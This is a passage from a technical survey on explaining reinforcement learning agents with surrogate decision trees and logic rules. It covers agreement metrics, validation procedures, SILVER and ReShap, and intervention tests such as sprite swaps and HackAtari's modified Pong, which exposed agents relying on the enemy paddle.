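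The method answers "why this action?" with the features tested on the tree's path that also lie on the action's causal chain in the graph. It answers "why not that action?" by moving a feature just across a threshold, for example from 3 barracks to 1.99, and looking up the tree's action for the changed input. If someone asks why the agent is training marines instead of building barracks, the answer is that the agent has fewer units than the desired 18, that marines make an attack possible, and that the goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings.

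This reads like a human explanation, but much of it comes from the graph, which describes the environment and not the agent. If the agent relied on an irrelevant feature and the tree correctly tested it, the method would remove that feature from the explanation and hide a mistake that the reader needs to find.

The researchers limited the tree to as many leaves as there were actions and measured how often it predicted the agent's action on six tasks. Agreement was 97% on cart-pole and on a StarCraft II scenario, 89% for a DQN on mountain car, and 73% for a DQN variant on LunarLander. Trees without the size limit did about equally well on most tasks and worse on the StarCraft II scenario.

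They also showed 90 people explanations of agents in three StarCraft II scenarios and asked them to predict the next action. With distal explanations, people were right 60%, 80% and 81% of the time, compared with 38%, 62% and 46% without explanations. The advantage over an earlier causal method was statistically clear only in the third scenario, where people had to choose their own next move in a joint task. The explanations therefore helped people cooperate with the agent, which is different from understanding why it acts.

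### Rules from inductive logic programming

Rules are an alternative to trees. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* chose them because they can describe part of a policy and leave the rest out, whereas a tree must give an action in every state. Inductive logic programming learns rules that refer to objects and the relations between them. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, give this example from a simulated warehouse, where two agents fetch shelves:

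`forward :- V1 <= 1; ego(n); good_shelf(north, V1).`

The symbol ":-" means "if". Under this rule, an agent moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a wanted shelf is at most one square to the north. V1 is a variable, so one rule covers every suitable distance. In a driving task, a variable can stand for any nearby vehicle, while a tree would need separate tests for each.

To learn such rules, people first choose the facts that a rule may mention. A program then translates each recorded state into those facts and pairs it with the action the agent took. Each pair is an example for which the rules should produce that action and no other. A learning system called ILASP searches the permitted rules for the shortest set that fits the examples.

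Veronese and colleagues use the activation rate to measure how well the rules agree with the agent. For each action, this is the percentage of times the agent took the action that the rules also produced it. In the warehouse, the overall rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so the final rules still missed most of the agent's choices. They describe the rules as readable and apparently meaningful, but plausible rules can be poor predictors. The rules for loading a shelf did better than those for movement, probably because an agent can reach the same place by many sequences of moves.

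Even a high activation rate would not guarantee good predictions, because several rules can apply at once and the measure doesn't penalise rules that also produce actions the agent didn't take. A set of rules that allowed every action in every state would score 100%. A comparison of rules with a surrogate tree should therefore also include how often the rules produce only the agent's action.

The researchers also scrambled one kind of fact at a time and recalculated the rate. It fell most when they scrambled what the agent was carrying or where the wanted shelves were, and least when they scrambled the other agent's position. They scrambled the facts given to the rules, not the agent's input, so the test shows only what the rules depend on. The agent might still respond to the other agent in ways the rules don't capture.

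### Matching the explanation to the question

Someone who asks why an agent didn't choose another action may want to know what would have to be different for the agent to choose it, which calls for a tree of tests. They may instead want to know what would have happened if the agent had chosen it, which calls for a lookahead tree.

| Question | Suitable form | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | Local tree of tests, or a rule that covers the state | Change the features it names and see whether the agent's action changes |
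| What would make the agent choose the other action? | Foil tree, or the nearest TripleTree leaf with that action | Run the agent in the altered state |
| What would the other action have led to? | Lookahead tree | Compare the simulator with recorded outcomes |
| What will the agent do next? | Lookahead tree, or TripleTree if there are only recordings | Compare the predicted actions with new episodes |

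For a DQN in an environment without randomness, a single simulated episode fully answers the last question, so no tree is needed. The agent takes one action in each state, and each action has one result.

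## Measuring how closely the tree matches the agent

The basic test of a surrogate tree is action agreement. For a set of test states D, it is

A(D) = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[T(s) = π(s)],

where |D| is the number of states, T(s) is the tree's action in state s, and π(s) is the agent's. The term in the sum is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 if they differ. The usual name for action agreement, fidelity, has other uses. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, use it to score sets of recorded episodes that demonstrate an agent's behaviour, with no tree involved.

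### A validation procedure

1. Fix how the agent acts. A DQN usually takes some random actions during training, so switch these off and label each state with the action that has the highest Q-value.
2. Let the agent play new episodes, from starting conditions that played no part in fitting the tree. Record every state and action.
3. Run the tree on each of these states and calculate the agreement.
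4. Let the tree play from the same starting conditions. Record its return, and the action the agent would have chosen in each state the tree reaches.
5. Calculate the agreement on the tree's states separately.
6. Refit the tree on different episodes and repeat steps 3 to 5 to see how much the results vary.

It is easy to extract rules from the wrong set of actions. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) extracted rules from eight agents trained on Acrobot and combined them into one policy. When several rules applied, choosing the one with the highest confidence worked worse than choosing at random. The rules described actions that the agents had drawn at random during training, but the test used each agent's most likely action. When Liu rebuilt the rules from the most likely actions, choosing by confidence worked better than choosing at random, although the exact reason for the reversal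 is still unclear.

Agents with memory complicate step 4, because their actions also depend on earlier observations. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) trains small networks to copy an agent that plays robot air hockey. To label the episodes a copy has played, the researchers feed the agent the whole sequence of observations, so its memory is up to date at every step.

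### Choosing the test states

Agreement on the states the agent visits measures how well the tree describes the agent's normal behavior, while agreement on the states the tree visits measures whether the two still match after the tree has made mistakes. Either figure can be higher. Suppose a LunarLander tree hovers until time runs out. If the agent would also fire the main engine in most of the hovering states, agreement on the tree's states is high, but the tree doesn't show how the agent lands. Liu describes a similar problem with coverage, the share of steps for which a policy has a rule. Coverage rises when the policy stays in the region its own rules describe.

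A close match on one set of states can guarantee a similar return, but the theorem that shows this doesn't cover decision trees. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the theorem, which limits how much worse a copy can be than an optimal policy, based on how far apart their actions are in the states the optimal policy visits. It applies only if both policies change smoothly with the state, and a decision tree's action jumps at its thresholds.

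A third option is to test on randomly generated states, which can reveal disagreements that don't occur in either policy's episodes. However, many of these states may be impossible. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added random noise to real census records, and about 73% of the results broke a physical constraint, for example by having a negative capital gain. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help. Similarly, a random LunarLander state could have a leg touching the ground while the craft is high in the air.

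An average over any set of states can also hide a region where the match is poor. Burger fitted simple models around 50 points at which a neural network was undecided between two classes. The mean squared difference between the simple model's probabilities and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 close to the point the model was supposed to explain. For an agent, it therefore makes sense to report agreement separately for the situations people will ask about, such as the last seconds before a landing.

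A tree's score also depends on how researchers separate test data from training data. Consecutive states in an episode are nearly identical, so if single states are randomly assigned to the test set, most will have a near copy in the training set, and a large tree can score well by memorising. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits trees to 100,000 states from 1,000 episodes and tests them on another 20,000. At about 100 states per episode, those 20,000 could be 200 complete new episodes or 20 more states from each old one. The second would be a much easier test, especially for trees with about 1,800 internal nodes.

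Holding out whole episodes solves this problem, as long as the episodes differ. In the car-racing task, where the car always starts at the same point, a new episode may repeat an old one, so the starting conditions would have to vary.

Finally, averaging over all steps gives long episodes more weight. Suppose a tree agrees with the agent on 99% of steps in nine cart-pole episodes of 500 steps, and on 50% of steps in one episode of 20. Agreement over all steps is 98.8%, but the average of the ten episodes' agreement rates is 94.1%. The short episode, in which the pole fell, hardly affects the 98.8% figure, although it may be the one that most needs explaining.

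### Common and rare actions

Suppose an agent does nothing in 900 of 1,000 test states, pushes left in 60 and pushes right in 40. A tree with a single leaf that always gives "do nothing" matches the agent in 90% of them without testing any feature. The table compares this tree with a larger one that has the same overall agreement.

| Agent's action | States | One-leaf tree matches | Larger tree matches |
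|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 900 | 810 |
| Left | 60 | 0 | 54 |
| Right | 40 | 0 | 36 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

The larger tree predicts 90% of the agent's pushes and the one-leaf tree predicts none, but the larger tree also predicts many pushes that the agent doesn't make. If its 90 mistakes in the "nothing" states are half left and half right, it predicts "left" 99 times, and the agent pushes left in only 54 of those cases. A full table of the agent's actions against the tree's predictions shows both the missed pushes and the falsely predicted ones.

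One way to take common actions into account is to measure how much the tree improves on a simple baseline. Burger defines a score called Target-Model Skill as

1 − (disagreement of the surrogate) / (disagreement of the baseline).

A score of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative score means worse than the baseline. Burger measures disagreement as the squared difference between probabilities, but the share of states where the tree and the agent choose different actions can be used instead. If the baseline always predicts the most common action and matches the agent in 90% of states, a tree with 95% agreement scores 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. If the agent takes its most common action in only half of the states, the same 95% agreement scores 1 − 5/50 = 0.9. Both trees in the table score 0, so this score can't replace the agreement for each action.

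### Disagreements that cost reward

With a DQN, one can also weight each disagreement by the Q-value it loses, as in VIPER's two-policy example:

L(D) = (1/|D|) × Σ [Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, T(s))].

Suppose one cart-pole tree disagrees with the agent in 5% of states, and in each of those states the agent's action is worth 100 and the tree's action is worth 99.8. The tree's average loss over all states is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Another tree disagrees in only 1% of states, but in those states the agent's action is worth 100 and the tree's is worth 9.6, so its average loss is 0.01 × 90.4 = 0.904. The second tree predicts the agent's actions better, but the first will probably earn a higher return.

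Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) argue in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* that weighting by Q-values leads methods such as VIPER to optimize for reward even when this reduces agreement with the agent. On one StarCraft II task, they found that VIPER's explanations were consistent with the agent only about 40% of the time. Their method therefore adds a measure of agreement to the training feedback. However, the weighted loss is also zero wherever the tree and the agent agree, so minimizing it conflicts with maximizing agreement only when the tree is too small to match the agent everywhere. A report on a surrogate should therefore give the unweighted agreement as well as the Q-value loss.

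A surrogate tree almost never matches an agent's continuous actions exactly, so researchers measure the size of the error instead. For ORCAID, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report the mean squared error of the actions separately from the return. They suggest that small action errors greatly affected stability on a task where the agent balances a stick. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) also reports the squared error and a correlation score for the actions separately from the success rate and return the tree achieves when it acts. Correlation alone is not enough, because a tree that always applied half the agent's force would still correlate perfectly with the agent.

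### Agreement over a whole episode

A tree can agree with the agent on most steps and still rarely match it through a whole episode. If the two agree on 98% of steps and each step is independent, the chance that they agree on every step of a 200-step episode is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. On average, they disagree four times per episode, first at about step 50. With 99.9% agreement, the chance of a full match rises to 82%.

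Real disagreements tend to occur in similar states, so they aren't independent. If they all fell in one episode out of ten, and the tree disagreed with the agent on 20% of that episode's steps, overall agreement would still be 98%, but 90% of episodes would match throughout. The number of steps before the first disagreement is easy to record and distinguishes clustered disagreements from scattered ones. In an environment without randomness, it also shows how long the tree would follow the agent's path from the same starting state.

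### SILVER: fitting a surrogate to boundary states

ReShap, a method published in November 2026, illustrates several of these problems. It developed from SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, tested on cart-pole and mountain car. SILVER uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the features. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when the features are added in every possible order. The procedure is:

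1. Record the states from 100 episodes and calculate each feature's Shapley value in each state.
2. Sort the states into as many clusters as there are actions, so that states with similar Shapley values are together.
3. For each pair of clusters, find boundary states about equally far from both centres, where the agent should be undecided between two actions.
4. Fit a linear formula to the boundary states.

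For a cart-pole DQN, the result was a single oblique test: push left if

−0.5x − 0.687v − 1.09θ − ω − 0.018 > 0,

where x and v are the cart's position and velocity and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The rules for all three agents, a DQN and two others trained with PPO and A2C (another method that learns action probabilities), earned the full 500 in ten test episodes. On mountain car, the rules for PPO and A2C beat their agents, while the DQN's rule did slightly worse than the DQN. Li, Siddique and Cao compared the returns but not the actions, so these results show that the rules play well, not that they describe the agents.

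*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended SILVER to Atari games by labelling each boundary state with the action the agent takes there. It used one boundary state per pair of actions, which gave 36 states for the nine actions of MsPacman and 153 for the 18 actions of RoadRunner, very little data for models with 16 features. Agreement also predicted return poorly. One surrogate agreed with its agent 82.9% of the time but performed badly, while another agreed only 54.7% of the time and outperformed its agent.

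### ReShap: fitting a surrogate to all visited states

In ReShap, Qian and colleagues no longer select boundary states. The new procedure is:

1. Train a DQN, a PPO agent and an A2C agent on each of three environments: MsPacman, RoadRunner and LunarLander.
2. Let each agent play 1,000 episodes, and record every state and action.
3. For the two Atari games, use a neural network to reduce the screen to 16 features. LunarLander already has eight physical features.
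4. Calculate Shapley values to describe how much each feature contributes to the agent's actions.
5. Fit a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to all the recorded states and actions.
6. Measure each surrogate's agreement with the agent and its return.

SILVER uses Shapley values to determine which states the surrogate learns from, whereas ReShap's surrogates would be the same without step 4 because the Shapley values don't affect them. The ReShap tree therefore just copies the agent's actions, and it is trained only on states the agent visited.

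Qian and colleagues also fitted linear rules on cart-pole, and these performed about as well as SILVER's. For PPO, SILVER's rule gives equal weight to the pole's angle and angular velocity, but ReShap's gives the angle 6.5 times as much weight. The SILVER weights are those published in 2025, so the two rules may come from different agents. The comparison still shows that very different rules can earn similar returns.

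The next table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of its agent's.

| Environment and agent | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
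| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

Linear regression does badly because it treats the action numbers as quantities. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If left and right fit a state about equally well, the formula can predict their average, 2, and fire the main engine. Logistic regression avoids this by calculating a separate score for each action and choosing the highest.

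The table omits the A2C agents on the two Atari games because each took the same action in every recorded state (action 8 in all 173,506 states of MsPacman and action 4 in all 278,159 states of RoadRunner). Each fitted tree has one leaf and matches its agent perfectly, but the majority-action baseline also agrees 100% of the time, so these results can't be used to judge how well the method works. Target-Model Skill is undefined for these agents because the baseline's perfect agreement would require dividing by zero.

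The most informative result is for the DQN on LunarLander. The tree agreed with the DQN on 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the DQN's return. Logistic regression agreed on fewer states, 73.0%, but earned 198.4% of the DQN's return. If disagreements were independent, 78% agreement would put the first one at about the fifth step on average, so the tree soon reaches states that the DQN might never visit, which makes its low return unsurprising.

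The logistic regression plays better than the DQN but copies it poorly, choosing a different action in 27% of the tested states. Its higher return means that, overall, its different choices were improvements. Someone who studied the regression to understand the DQN would see a more competent policy and could miss the mistakes that lower the DQN's return.

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That order suits a policy that will replace the agent, but agreement should come first when the tree is meant to explain the agent.

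The percentages are also hard to interpret because returns on LunarLander can be negative. A score of 198.4% means a return of about 40 if the DQN's return was 20, and about 238 if it was 120. Only the second reaches the 200 usually needed to solve the task. The printed trees also stop at depth three, while the agreement and return figures come from the full, unpruned trees.

### Reporting checklist

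Someone who presents a surrogate tree should report the following:

- Majority-action baseline: the agreement of a one-leaf tree that always gives the agent's most common action, measured on the same test states.
- Agreement per action: a table of the agent's actions against the tree's, with the number of states in each cell. For a DQN, add the average Q-value lost.
- Agreement on both sets of visited states: one figure for the agent's episodes and one for the tree's, with the number of episodes in each. All of these should be new episodes.
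- Return: the actual returns of the tree and the agent from the same starting conditions, rather than just a percentage, with their spread over episodes.
- Tree size: the number of tests and leaves in the tree that produced the results. Depth alone can sound deceptively small. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trees of depth 15 have about 1,800 tests, and trees of depth 20 have about 4,200. If readers see a pruned version, it needs its own agreement score.
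- Variation across refits: the range of all these figures when the tree is fitted to different sets of episodes, and whether the refitted trees test the same features. A steady agreement score isn't enough, because Burger found that changing how the training data were sampled altered the weights in an explanation without a comparable change in how well it matched the model. Similar-looking rules aren't enough either. In Liu's experiments, pairs of agents shared 56% of their combined rules on average, yet they chose the same action in only 51.4% of new states, no better than chance. The refitted trees' actions should therefore also be compared on new states.

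## Changing the inputs to find out what drives the actions

When two features are correlated, a surrogate tree can match the agent's actions while testing the feature that doesn't drive them. Researchers can check for this by changing one feature, holding the other fixed and seeing whether the agent's action changes.

### An example with Pong's enemy paddle

Take an invented Pong agent that responds only to the two paddles. It moves up if the enemy's paddle is higher than its own, and down otherwise. A surrogate tree for this agent has a single test, and moves up if the ball is higher than the agent's paddle. The enemy's paddle follows the ball, so the two rules rarely differ. In 1,000 visited states, the counts might be:

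| | Ball higher (tree moves up) | Ball lower (tree moves down) |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy higher (agent moves up) | 490 | 10 |
| Enemy lower (agent moves down) | 10 | 490 |

The tree matches the agent in 980 states, or 98%, and does equally well on upward and downward moves. A one-leaf tree would match only 50%. By these measures of agreement, the tree is an excellent surrogate, but it misidentifies what drives the agent's actions.

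Now suppose we erase the enemy's paddle from all 1,000 states and change nothing else. The tree chooses the same actions as before, because none of its tests involve the enemy's paddle. The agent's actions depend on how its network handles a missing paddle. If the network responds as though the paddle were at the bottom of the screen, the agent always moves down, so its action changes in 500 states and its agreement with the tree falls to 50%.

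Moving an object gives a clearer result than hiding it, because the outcome no longer depends on how the network handles a gap:

| Change to the 1,000 states | Tree's action changes | Agent's action changes | Agreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| Hide the enemy | 0 | 500 | 50% |
| Move the enemy to the other side of the agent's height | 0 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Move the ball to the other side of the agent's height | 1,000 | 0 | 2% |

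The last column shows action agreement on the changed states. If the tree tests the features that drive the agent's actions, agreement should stay high whichever feature we change.

The agent follows the enemy in all 20 states where the ball and the enemy are on opposite sides, which provides some evidence without an intervention. But such states are rare, and there would be none if the correlation were perfect. They also tend to occur when both objects are almost level with the agent's paddle, so a slightly wrong threshold could explain the disagreement just as well.

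### Swapping sprites in 13 Atari games

In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) tried to test whether a surrogate relies on the same features as its agent. For each of 13 games, they trained a Rainbow agent, which combines several improvements to the DQN, for a million steps.

To get readable features, they split each frame into sprites. The most common colour counts as background, and every connected patch of another colour becomes a sprite with a position and a velocity. This needs no human labelling, and they prove that the list of sprites preserves everything in the frame. Some of the resulting features are odd. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against bricks, the ball and paddle have the same colour, so they merge into a new sprite whenever they touch. In Boxing, the moving arms create many different sprites.

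They then recorded 25 episodes per game, which began with 0 to 24 idle steps, and fitted a scikit-learn tree to the agent's actions. They used the default settings, which don't limit depth, and the paper doesn't give the trees' sizes. Five more episodes, which began with 25 to 29 idle steps, served as unseen data. The "seen" column below comes from cross-validation within the first 25 episodes, and the last column comes from the swap test.

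| Game | Agreement, seen (%) | Agreement, unseen (%) | Agent's action changed after swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman | 98.0 | 97.4 | 94.6 |
| Pong | 90.3 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
| Breakout | 92.3 | 98.2 | 92.5 |
| Boxing | 74.1 | 58.0 | 86.0 |
| Seaquest | 93.2 | 99.0 | 76.8 |
| Qbert | 97.5 | 99.1 | 74.1 |
| Kung Fu Master | 98.7 | 99.9 | 73.6 |
| SpaceInvaders | 78.9 | 99.5 | 70.0 |
| Star Gunner | 87.5 | 95.0 | 69.2 |
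| Demon Attack | 87.7 | 67.8 | 62.7 |
| Atlantis | 89.5 | 96.2 | 54.8 |
| Gopher | 93.5 | 98.1 | 46.8 |
| Asterix | 95.7 | 95.7 | 40.6 |

On eight games, the tree agreed with the agent more often on unseen episodes than on seen ones, probably because these versions of the games involve little randomness, so an episode with 25 idle steps may largely repeat an earlier one. When the researchers made the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, agreement on unseen episodes dropped from 99.5% to 65.3% on SpaceInvaders and from 99.0% to 72.6% on Seaquest.

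The Breakout tree also has a correlated feature, the paddle's velocity. Its top three levels all concern the paddle, and one pattern is to keep moving left when the paddle is already moving left. Sieusahai and Guzdial find this intuitive. But the paddle's velocity results from the agent's earlier actions, so it would predict the next action even if the agent chose every action in response to the ball.

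For the swap test, they replaced the single tree with an ensemble of 100 trees, which predicted the agent's actions about equally well. They took 200 states per game from one of the training episodes and treated each as follows:

1. Use Shapley values to rank the sprites by their influence on the ensemble's prediction, and select the top 10%.
2. Search three levels of splits in each of the 100 trees. This divides the recorded states into eight groups per tree.
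3. Draw one state from each group, which gives 800 states.
4. Make 800 altered versions of the original state by giving the selected sprites the positions and velocities they have in each drawn state.
5. Keep the version that most lowers the ensemble's score for its original action.
6. Show that version to the agent and record whether its action changes.

The agent is used only in the last step, where its action changed in 72% of cases on average. Sieusahai and Guzdial conclude that the surrogate identifies the features the agent bases its decisions on.

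### What a 72% change rate can mean

For comparison, the paper doesn't report how often swapping arbitrary sprites changes the agent's action, and that rate could be high. An agent that responded to any unfamiliar frame by picking one of MsPacman's nine actions at random would change its action 89% of the time, close to the measured 94.6%.

The procedure also tends to produce unfamiliar frames, because it picks the most extreme of 800 candidates and mixes sprites from different moments. Some unfamiliarity is unavoidable, because separating two correlated features requires a combination that seldom occurs in play, such as a ball at the top of the screen with the enemy's paddle at the bottom. We therefore have to measure how much the unfamiliarity alone affects the agent.

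In Boxing, the agent's action changed in 86% of cases, although the single tree matched the agent in only 58% of unseen states. Sieusahai and Guzdial take results like this as evidence that a surrogate can find the important features even when it predicts poorly. That is possible, and the swapped states did come from a training episode, where the surrogate fits better. But if a weak surrogate passes the test this easily, almost any surrogate might. Across the 13 games, the surrogate's agreement with the agent in unseen states is almost uncorrelated with how often the agent's action changed (−0.13).

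In the invented Pong example, the surrogate can also pass the test while being wrong about whether the agent follows the ball or the enemy. The surrogate and the agent both use the height of the agent's own paddle, so both change their actions if the swap moves that paddle from below the ball and the enemy to above them both. The same problem could occur in any game where the player's own position matters. The procedure also can't find drivers that the surrogate missed, because it swaps only sprites that the surrogate ranks highly.

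### A swap test with controls

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) distinguish three kinds of change to a game image. A distortion changes pixels but not the state of the game. A semantics-preserving change alters the state but keeps the concept under study, for example by mirroring the whole scene. A "fat-hand" change alters other relevant things along with the intended one. Most of the controls below are meant to detect distortions and fat-hand changes.

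1. Take states from new episodes that the agent plays. For a DQN, record how far the best action's Q-value leads, because tiny changes can flip a close decision.
2. Redraw each state without moving anything. If the agent's action changes, the drawing method is distorting the image.
3. Swap the sprites that the surrogate ranks highest.
4. In a fresh copy of the same state, swap equally many randomly chosen sprites. Move them about as far and change about as many pixels.
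5. In another copy, swap only sprites that the surrogate ignores.
6. Use only positions that the game itself could produce. If possible, edit the game's state and let the game draw the frames, including the earlier frames in the agent's input.
7. After every swap, compare the agent's new action with the one the surrogate predicts for the changed state.

The main result has to be compared with the result of the random swaps. Suppose top-ranked swaps change the agent's action in 72% of 200 states. If random swaps change it in 12%, the surrogate's ranking has identified inputs that affect the agent's actions. If random swaps change it in 68%, the difference is only 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance with so few states.

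Swapping the sprites that the tree ignores tests whether it has left out something that drives the agent's actions. In the Pong example, the tree ignores the enemy but the agent relies on it, so moving the enemy would change the agent's action and expose the error. The final comparison is stricter than checking only whether the action changes, because the tree must also predict the agent's new action.

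*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) controls for the number of pixels changed in its Breakout tests. One test recolours the bricks, and another recolours a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above.

### How a readable agent exposed a shortcut in Pong

The best-known case of a tree pointing to an unexpected driver of an agent's actions comes from SCoBots, the concept-bottleneck agents of Delfosse and colleagues. PPO trains a small neural network to choose actions based on concepts such as the distance between two objects, and VIPER then fits a decision tree to the network.

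For one state in Pong, the researchers followed the tree's path and found that it tested the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. They therefore looked at how the enemy's paddle moves and found that it follows the ball with a small delay. They suggest that this paddle may even be a more reliable signal than the ball, because the ball flickers on screen.

They then made the enemy in Pong invisible, though it still played, and tested both the concept agents and ordinary deep agents trained on pixels with PPO. Both kinds had beaten the enemy easily in the normal game, but their performance now fell to that of random play. The performance of DQNs dropped similarly.

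The researchers repaired the concept agent by deleting the enemy from its list of objects and retraining it. The new agent could play with the enemy visible or hidden. Its average return in ordinary Pong was 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the version with all concepts, so it did no worse when it ignored the enemy. The researchers also removed other concepts, such as colour, so the two versions differ in more than the enemy. An extra reward for staying level with the ball also produced agents that didn't rely on the enemy.

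VIPER fitted the tree to the concept agent's network, so the tree is evidence about that agent only. Even for that agent, it isn't conclusive, because CART could have picked the enemy's height only because it nearly matches the ball's. The concept agent's failure when the enemy disappeared is stronger evidence.

The deep agent had no tree, and the concept agent's tree alone gave no grounds for claims about the deep agent. The researchers got the idea for an experiment from that tree. The deep agent's return dropped in the experiment, which is the evidence that it depended on the enemy.

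Pong agents can use other unnecessary information. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that constantly checks the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle, although it needs neither to win. A surrogate tree whose features leave out the score could not show that the agent uses it.

### The idle enemy

If the enemy is hidden, the agent might fail only because it has never seen a screen with one paddle. A second version of Pong, from *HackAtari* (2024), avoids this problem by keeping the enemy visible but breaking its link to the ball. *HackAtari* is a toolkit that changes Atari games by overwriting their memory. Whenever the ball travels towards the agent, the toolkit resets the enemy's height to its previous value, so the enemy stands still until the agent has hit the ball.

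In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran six types of agent on this version without retraining them. Scores range from −21 to 21, and each figure is the average of the middle half of the episodes.

| Agent | Normal Pong | Idle enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 (a DQN variant) | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN (a DQN variant) | 19 | −18 |
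| M-DQN (a DQN variant) | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six went from winning to losing badly. This supports the earlier finding for deep agents, since the screen now contains all the usual objects. IMPALA, a method that learns from many copies of the game in parallel, hardly changed, and its two confidence intervals overlap. So the shortcut is common but not inevitable, and anyone explaining a particular Pong agent has to test that agent for it.

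The scores cover whole games, so they don't show which actions changed. To find out, one could take single states, vary only the enemy's height and record the action each time. Finding out where the network represents the enemy would require intervening on its internal activations.

### Editing the INTERPRETER program

The Pong program that Kohler and colleagues extracted with INTERPRETER contains a milder form of the same shortcut in one of its six conditions. In some states where the ball is towards the enemy's side of the screen, this condition makes the program move one way if the enemy's height is at most 0.25 (in normalised units) and the other way otherwise.

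The researchers replaced "enemy's height" with "ball's height" in that line and left the threshold alone. The edited program scored about as well as before in normal Pong, and it no longer performed worse when the enemy stood still. This repair didn't require retraining, unlike the concept agent's.

Intervening on the program in this way shows that it relied on the enemy in that branch and didn't need to. The edit left the PPO agent unchanged, so it doesn't show whether the agent used the enemy's position. If the agent does follow the enemy, the edited program may explain it less well than the original.

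When Kohler and colleagues ranked the features of their 16-node Pong tree by importance, the vertical distance between paddle and ball came first. The ranking would not have revealed that a single test on the enemy was enough to make the program play worse once the enemy stopped moving.

### Other modified games

By 2025, HackAtari had grown from 50 variations of 16 games to more than 224 variations of 33 games. Blüml and colleagues mostly used variations that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. An agent could fail on a harder game because of the added difficulty, so failure on an easier one is better evidence that the agent relied on something the change removed.

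About 130 people took part in a test of this assumption. Each practised one of 15 games, then played both the original and a variation. People scored higher on the variation than on the original in 13 of the games. They did slightly worse on the variation of BankHeist and clearly worse on that of MsPacman, which changes the maze. Most agents lost a large share of their score on most of the variations, and even IMPALA lost more than half on 10 of the 15.

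To compare games with different scoring, they calculate the performance change

PC = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M and R are the scores of the agent and of random play in the original game, and M′ and R′ are the same scores in the variation. Random play scores about −20.7 in Pong. If that also holds with an idle enemy, the DQN's score above random falls from 39.7 to 5.7, and the performance change is −86%.

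Two variations of Breakout come close to a controlled comparison. Colouring all the bricks red left the DQN's score about the same, at 144 compared with 123 in the original, but colouring the paddle and ball red cut it to 4. The DQN therefore depends much more on the appearance of the paddle and ball than on that of the bricks. A surrogate tree that tests only positions and velocities would miss this dependence, because it would choose the same actions after either change. In SpaceInvaders, moving the shields three pixels to the right, a shift that many human players wouldn't notice, reduced the DQN's score from 4,173 to 475.

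Agents that use object lists were unaffected by most colour changes but still struggled when the gameplay changed. The tree-based SCoBots were the most robust, losing less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 games.

A lower score isn't always evidence of a shortcut. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo should climb to her captive joey, but agents learn to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys for points. When one variation removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, the DQN's score drops from 9,669 to 19. Without monkeys to punch, the agent's score would collapse even if it perceived everything correctly. The drop shows that the agent hadn't learned to climb, but it doesn't show which features drove its individual actions.

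Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *JAXtari* that some modifications change the goal or the best strategy, which makes comparisons ambiguous. They rebuilt Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly instead of overwriting memory. PPO agents trained on 15 of these games lost performance under most modifications, including some that made the game simpler. Researchers can also use the software to move an object or hide a variable between two steps, which a controlled swap test requires. However, the rebuilt games differ slightly from the originals, and agents don't transfer reliably between the two. HackAtari is therefore the better choice for explaining an agent trained on the original games.

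Such tests are becoming a normal part of evaluating agents. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains agents on 13 games and also tests them on HackAtari variations.

### Saliency maps face the same problem

A saliency map is an alternative to a tree that needs no list of features. It colours the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output. It can be made by blurring a small region or painting over a whole object, then measuring how much the output changes. Both methods intervene on the input, but they usually distort it, because the result is often an image that the game would never produce.

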